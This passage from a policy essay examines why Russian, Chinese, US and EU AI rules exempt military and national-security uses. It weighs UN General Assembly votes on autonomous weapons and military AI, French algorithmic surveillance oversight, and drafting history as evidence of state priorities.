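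The government and its critics agree that the program exists but disagree about how to characterise it. The government stresses that the algorithms do not read the content of messages and that the services need further authorisation to identify the person a match concerns. La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group behind the EU court case, considers the method mass surveillance because the algorithms must process the data of people who are not under suspicion.

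This program has more outside control than any of the military examples. The prime minister authorises each algorithm after the commission gives its opinion. Since 2021, if the prime minister overrides an objection, France's highest administrative court normally has to rule before the service can start. A resident can complain to the commission and then to the court. They learn whether the service broke the law, but if it didn't, they aren't told whether it watched them.

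A voluntary code would add almost nothing to the existing controls. Removing the national security exemption from the AI Act could add more if the program counted as high-risk, because the service would then have to document how it built the algorithm and how accurate it is. The existing controls deal mostly with whether the service may look at the data and less with how often the software is wrong. This gap is smaller than the one for targeting programs, but it matters to anyone the software flags by mistake.

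Other domestic systems escape the AI Act's requirements for reasons unrelated to the national security exemption, so ending that exemption alone would not cover them. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs police and migration databases, is building tools that profile travellers by algorithm. Statewatch points out that the Act exempts the EU's large-scale databases until 2030 and lets providers assess for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list belongs there. Senior police officers lobbied governments for exceptions of this kind.

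### What a voluntary code could add

Defenders of the exemptions can accept much of this and still doubt that a code would make a difference. An army could ignore a voluntary code as easily as a company can, and Pentagon officials don't always follow even their own department's AI guidance. This argument is largely right about voluntary codes, so removing the civilian limit from Russia's code would protect nobody in a war.

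A published standard that covers military uses might still help people inside the system, such as an engineer who objects to a contract or a legislator who questions a general. But the Anthropic dispute suggests this help is limited, since the government punished the company for insisting on two restrictions. Crootof concludes that private companies should not have to guard against the misuse of military AI, which seems right.

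The reply doesn't work for binding laws. The exemption in the AI Act removes duties that a regulator could enforce with fines, for example on face recognition software that an intelligence service uses. Even without the exemption, a targeting program like Maven would face few specific duties unless legislators added a category for it, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes policing, border control and recruitment but not the choice of targets in war.

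The rule that would have mattered most in Minab is one that makes target vetting compulsory and gives someone outside the command the right to find out whether the vetting had been done. A legislature could put that rule into a defence law without changing any AI ethics code.

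## What the wording shows about state priorities

A government that exempts its armed forces from an AI ethics code may want to use AI in war without restrictions. Critics often infer this from the exemption alone, but at least three other explanations fit the same wording. Better evidence comes from who drafted the text, what the state publishes for its armed forces, and how its diplomats vote when other countries propose limits on military AI.

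### Four explanations for the same clause

A government may exempt its military from an AI ethics code because it expects to use AI in ways the code would forbid. If so, the officials who benefit from the exemption probably asked for it, and the same government probably resists limits elsewhere, such as in treaty talks.

The drafters may instead have had no authority over the army. An industry association can't give orders to soldiers, and in most countries neither can a science ministry. If so, the exclusion should begin roughly where the drafters' powers end, and whoever commands the army should be able to write separate rules.

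Some codes exist mainly to persuade customers and foreign partners to trust and buy the country's software. A passage on military uses would not help sell a program that approves loans. Signs of this purpose are companies among the drafters, a public list of members and efforts to promote the code abroad.

The exclusion may simply have been copied, which probably happens more often than critics assume. Lawyers reuse wording that has caused no trouble before. If they did so here, nearly the same exclusion should appear in older texts, perhaps on quite different subjects.

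Several of these explanations can apply to the same clause. But a government's wish to act without restrictions explains exemptions in binding laws better than exemptions in voluntary codes, because it gains little by exempting its army from a code that nobody has to follow.

### Votes at the UN General Assembly

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes on them again in December. Because states vote on the same text at the same time, their votes are easier to compare than national codes.

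The table gives the votes for, against and abstaining. The larger EU members are Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. UN press releases name only the states that opposed a text or abstained, so "for" generally means a state was on neither list.

| Resolution | Committee | Full Assembly | Russia | China | United States | Larger EU members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Against | Abstained | For | For |
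| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Against | Abstained | For | For, but Poland abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against | For, but Poland abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163–5–9 | No result reported by early December | Against | Abstained | Against | None against |
| Military AI, 2024 | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | Against | For | For | For |
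| Military AI, 2025 | 166–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Against | For | Against | For |

The Assembly had no resolution on military AI in general in 2023, and no tally for a 2026 text had appeared by early December.

Attendance accounts for much of the apparent fall in committee support for resolutions on autonomous weapons until 2025 and the recovery that followed. In 2024, the committee's 161 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) rose to 166 a month later, with Botswana and Grenada among the states that added a vote (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). The total also rose after the 2025 committee vote, which had 156 in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

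The texts also became more demanding, so a state could change its vote without changing its policy. In 2024 the Assembly called for talks in New York open to all states. In 2025 it asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and in 2026 the committee asked them to move on to negotiations.

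A state may vote against a text while agreeing with its main demand. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia were among the nine, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they presumably objected to something else, such as the resolution's reference to eliminating those weapons, or to other states setting conditions for their arsenals.

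### Russia

The evidence suggests that the Russian code exempts military uses mainly to build commercial trust, and also because its drafters had no authority over the army. Technology companies led the drafting, and the organisers publish a register of members and have recruited signatories in Belarus and Africa. The government has similar priorities in its 2026 law, which focuses on supporting domestic models.

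*AI Ethics in Focus on Interdisciplinary Research and Development of National Approaches* (Ignatyev, 2022), a paper from the foreign ministry's university, recommends promoting national approaches to AI ethics internationally. It lists the areas of life that the debate on AI ethics touches, from education to ecology and intellectual property. The list is open-ended but does not mention defence.

Russia has since taken a similar exclusion to the UN, in a draft on AI governance that concerns only non-military AI. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved the draft in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the EU objected. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said the draft's supporters wanted to build their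 digital future without dictates from a few countries and corporations, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

The exclusion in that draft is very weak evidence of state priorities, because it is standard UN language. The United States sponsored a general resolution on AI in March 2024 and China sponsored another that July, and both covered only the "non-military domain". The UN General Assembly deals with weapons in a different committee.

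Russia's conduct is much better evidence than its code that it wants to avoid limits on military AI. Russia is the only one of the four to have opposed every resolution in the table. In 2022 its delegation told the UN that autonomous weapons do not feel revenge, panic or fear, and that greater accuracy could reduce harm to civilians. The March 2026 bill, which excluded defence and state security, is also better evidence than the code, because the government behind it could have proposed regulating the FSB, which the AI Alliance had no power to regulate.

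Even Russian obstruction needs careful interpretation. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia blocked the opening of November's CCW conference over the EU's speaking rights. Russia's later objections to the wording of the mandate clearly concerned AI, unlike the dispute over speaking rights.

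The votes and statements show what Russia wants, and they would be the same if the ethics code did not exist. The code's scope sentence adds almost nothing to that evidence.

### China

China's norms most likely do not mention the armed forces because the civilian committee that wrote them had limited authority, and the Central Military Commission runs the army. The committee may also have followed its own precedent, since its 2019 principles for responsible AI did not mention the military either.

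The Chinese state as a whole is unlikely to be indifferent to military AI. In 2017 the State Council published a national AI plan that called for closer integration of civilian and military work and for AI to support command decisions and defence equipment. Officials evidently write readily about military AI when promoting it. They have published much less about limits on its use, which may reflect the state's priorities, but the published record would look the same if the army kept its rules secret.

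The evidence is mixed on whether Beijing also wants to avoid limits on its military use of AI. China has supported the general resolutions on military AI but abstained on those about autonomous weapons four years in a row. So it accepts broad discussion but withholds support when the text points towards a treaty on a particular kind of weapon. Abstaining lets it keep its options open, which would fit the deliberate ambiguity that Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson describe.

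In 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They also defined such weapons narrowly, partly as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. A drone that searches an area for tanks would not be covered if its operator could shut it off. Preventing machines from choosing targets was therefore probably not the government's main aim.

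### The United States

The American exclusions come largely from older law. In 1981 Congress exempted the Pentagon from certain rules on buying computers if the equipment served any of several listed military and intelligence purposes. Almost the same list now defines a "national security system", and the White House relies on that definition to limit its rules on AI, although Congress did not write the list with programs that propose targets in mind.

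The separate defence rules suggest that the White House left the Pentagon out of one set of rules because it expected another set to apply. The other innocent explanations are weak here. The president can instruct the Pentagon as well as the civilian agencies, so a lack of authority can't be the reason, and a memorandum to federal agencies has little to do with selling software.

The division of labour has changed a great deal in practice, but the wording has not. The Biden and Trump budget offices used the same sentence to exclude national security systems, but the Trump administration has withdrawn the Biden-era limits on those systems. American diplomats voted for both UN resolutions in 2024 and against both in 2025. Given this reversal, the clause is poor evidence of either administration's policy.

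The most direct evidence of a wish to avoid limits on military AI is Defense Secretary Hegseth's demand in January 2026 for models without usage limits beyond the law. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding text on autonomous weapons because states could revise it as the technology changed. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

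The American votes are weaker evidence than they look, because the United States has been voting against many measures. According to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), it opposed six texts on conventional arms at the October 2026 committee meeting that dealt with autonomous weapons, and cast the only vote against four of them. One of those four was a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, which states had adopted without a vote from 2022 to 2025.

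The United States also objects to UN involvement in civilian AI. In February 2026 it strongly opposed a scientific panel on the effects of AI, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The US delegation's explanation fits this pattern. The 2025 resolution on military AI did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva, yet the United States told the committee that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links this stance to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. A state can reject UN control and still accept strict rules at home, so the vote alone does not show how tightly Washington wants to regulate its own forces.

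### The European Union

The EU's military exclusion and its national security exclusion probably have different explanations. Limited authority and copying from earlier laws explain most of the military exclusion. The treaties limit what the EU may legislate on foreign and security policy. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already left out defence and state security, and later laws on digital privacy contained similar exclusions.

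The EU's national security exclusion is the clearest sign in any of the four texts that governments wanted to avoid restrictions. The Commission had left it out, and the governments, whose intelligence services benefit from it, added it and asked for more than EU law clearly required. This conclusion is fairly safe only because the EU published its drafts. If readers had only the final text, Recital 24 would make the whole exemption look like respect for the treaties.

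The same clause covers countries that disagree about military AI. Austria introduced the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons with 43 other states, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). In November 2026 Austria joined Belgium, Ireland and four states outside the EU in proposing 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol.

Poland abstained on the resolutions in 2024 and 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained in 2024 but not in 2025. All five countries border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine, so they may have worried about accepting limits that Russia would ignore. Germany, France, Italy and Spain supported the resolutions from 2023 to 2025.

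Article 2(3) applies the same exemption to Austria and Poland, so it does not show which of them wants a treaty. National defence papers and UN votes are much better guides to what individual member states want.

### Comparative studies of codes and strategies

Researchers have compared AI ethics documents mostly by coding their contents. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents, about a fifth of them issued by companies and another fifth by government bodies. It sorted their contents into 11 themes, none of them about war, and found that the documents converged on five: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy.

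*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 guidelines and included a category for military matters, dual use and the AI arms race. About a third of the guidelines touched on it, far fewer than covered privacy or fairness.

These counts matter for the four explanations. If most guidelines leave out the military regardless of who writes them, another code's silence is very weak evidence about its drafters. An express exclusion like Russia's is more informative because it shows that someone considered the army, though not what they thought about it.

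In *Towards Responsible AI in Defence*, Anand and Deng (2023) of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research compared the AI principles that states had adopted, looking for themes that armed forces could share, and found considerable overlap. This is useful to diplomats looking for common ground, but it makes states' motives harder to identify, since states with very different policies use much the same words. In a chapter of *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin trace the subject through international forums instead of national codes.

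Researchers cannot learn why a drafter left something out by counting words. They would need early drafts, comments from ministries, and interviews with the people involved. The EU's legislative record comes closest to providing these. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson do something similar, but only for China.

### Silence and translation

Codes that don't mention military uses are the hardest to interpret. The military rules may be secret. Russia's Defence Ministry, for example, adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022 but appears to have kept the text classified. The state may also be indifferent, which is the most likely reading of Kazakhstan's AI law, or another body may be responsible, as with China's Central Military Commission. Outsiders who have only the civilian code often can't tell which explanation applies. In a country with a freedom of information law, such as New Zealand,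 they can at least ask.

Translation also adds errors. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", and Russian does the same with *bezopasnost*. A translator has to choose one English word, which can make a principle about reliable products seem to concern the state, or the reverse. The two English versions of the rule on human control in China's norms can mislead readers in a similar way.

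Even an accurate translation can mislead if the legal meaning differs. China's norms forbid using AI to endanger national security, which the country's National Security Law of 2015 defines to include the security of the state's political power, the welfare of the people and sustainable economic development. An English reader might instead think of terrorism or foreign attack. Under the Chinese definition, software that helps people organise against the government could endanger national security, while the EU's Court of Justice would probably require proof of a much graver threat.
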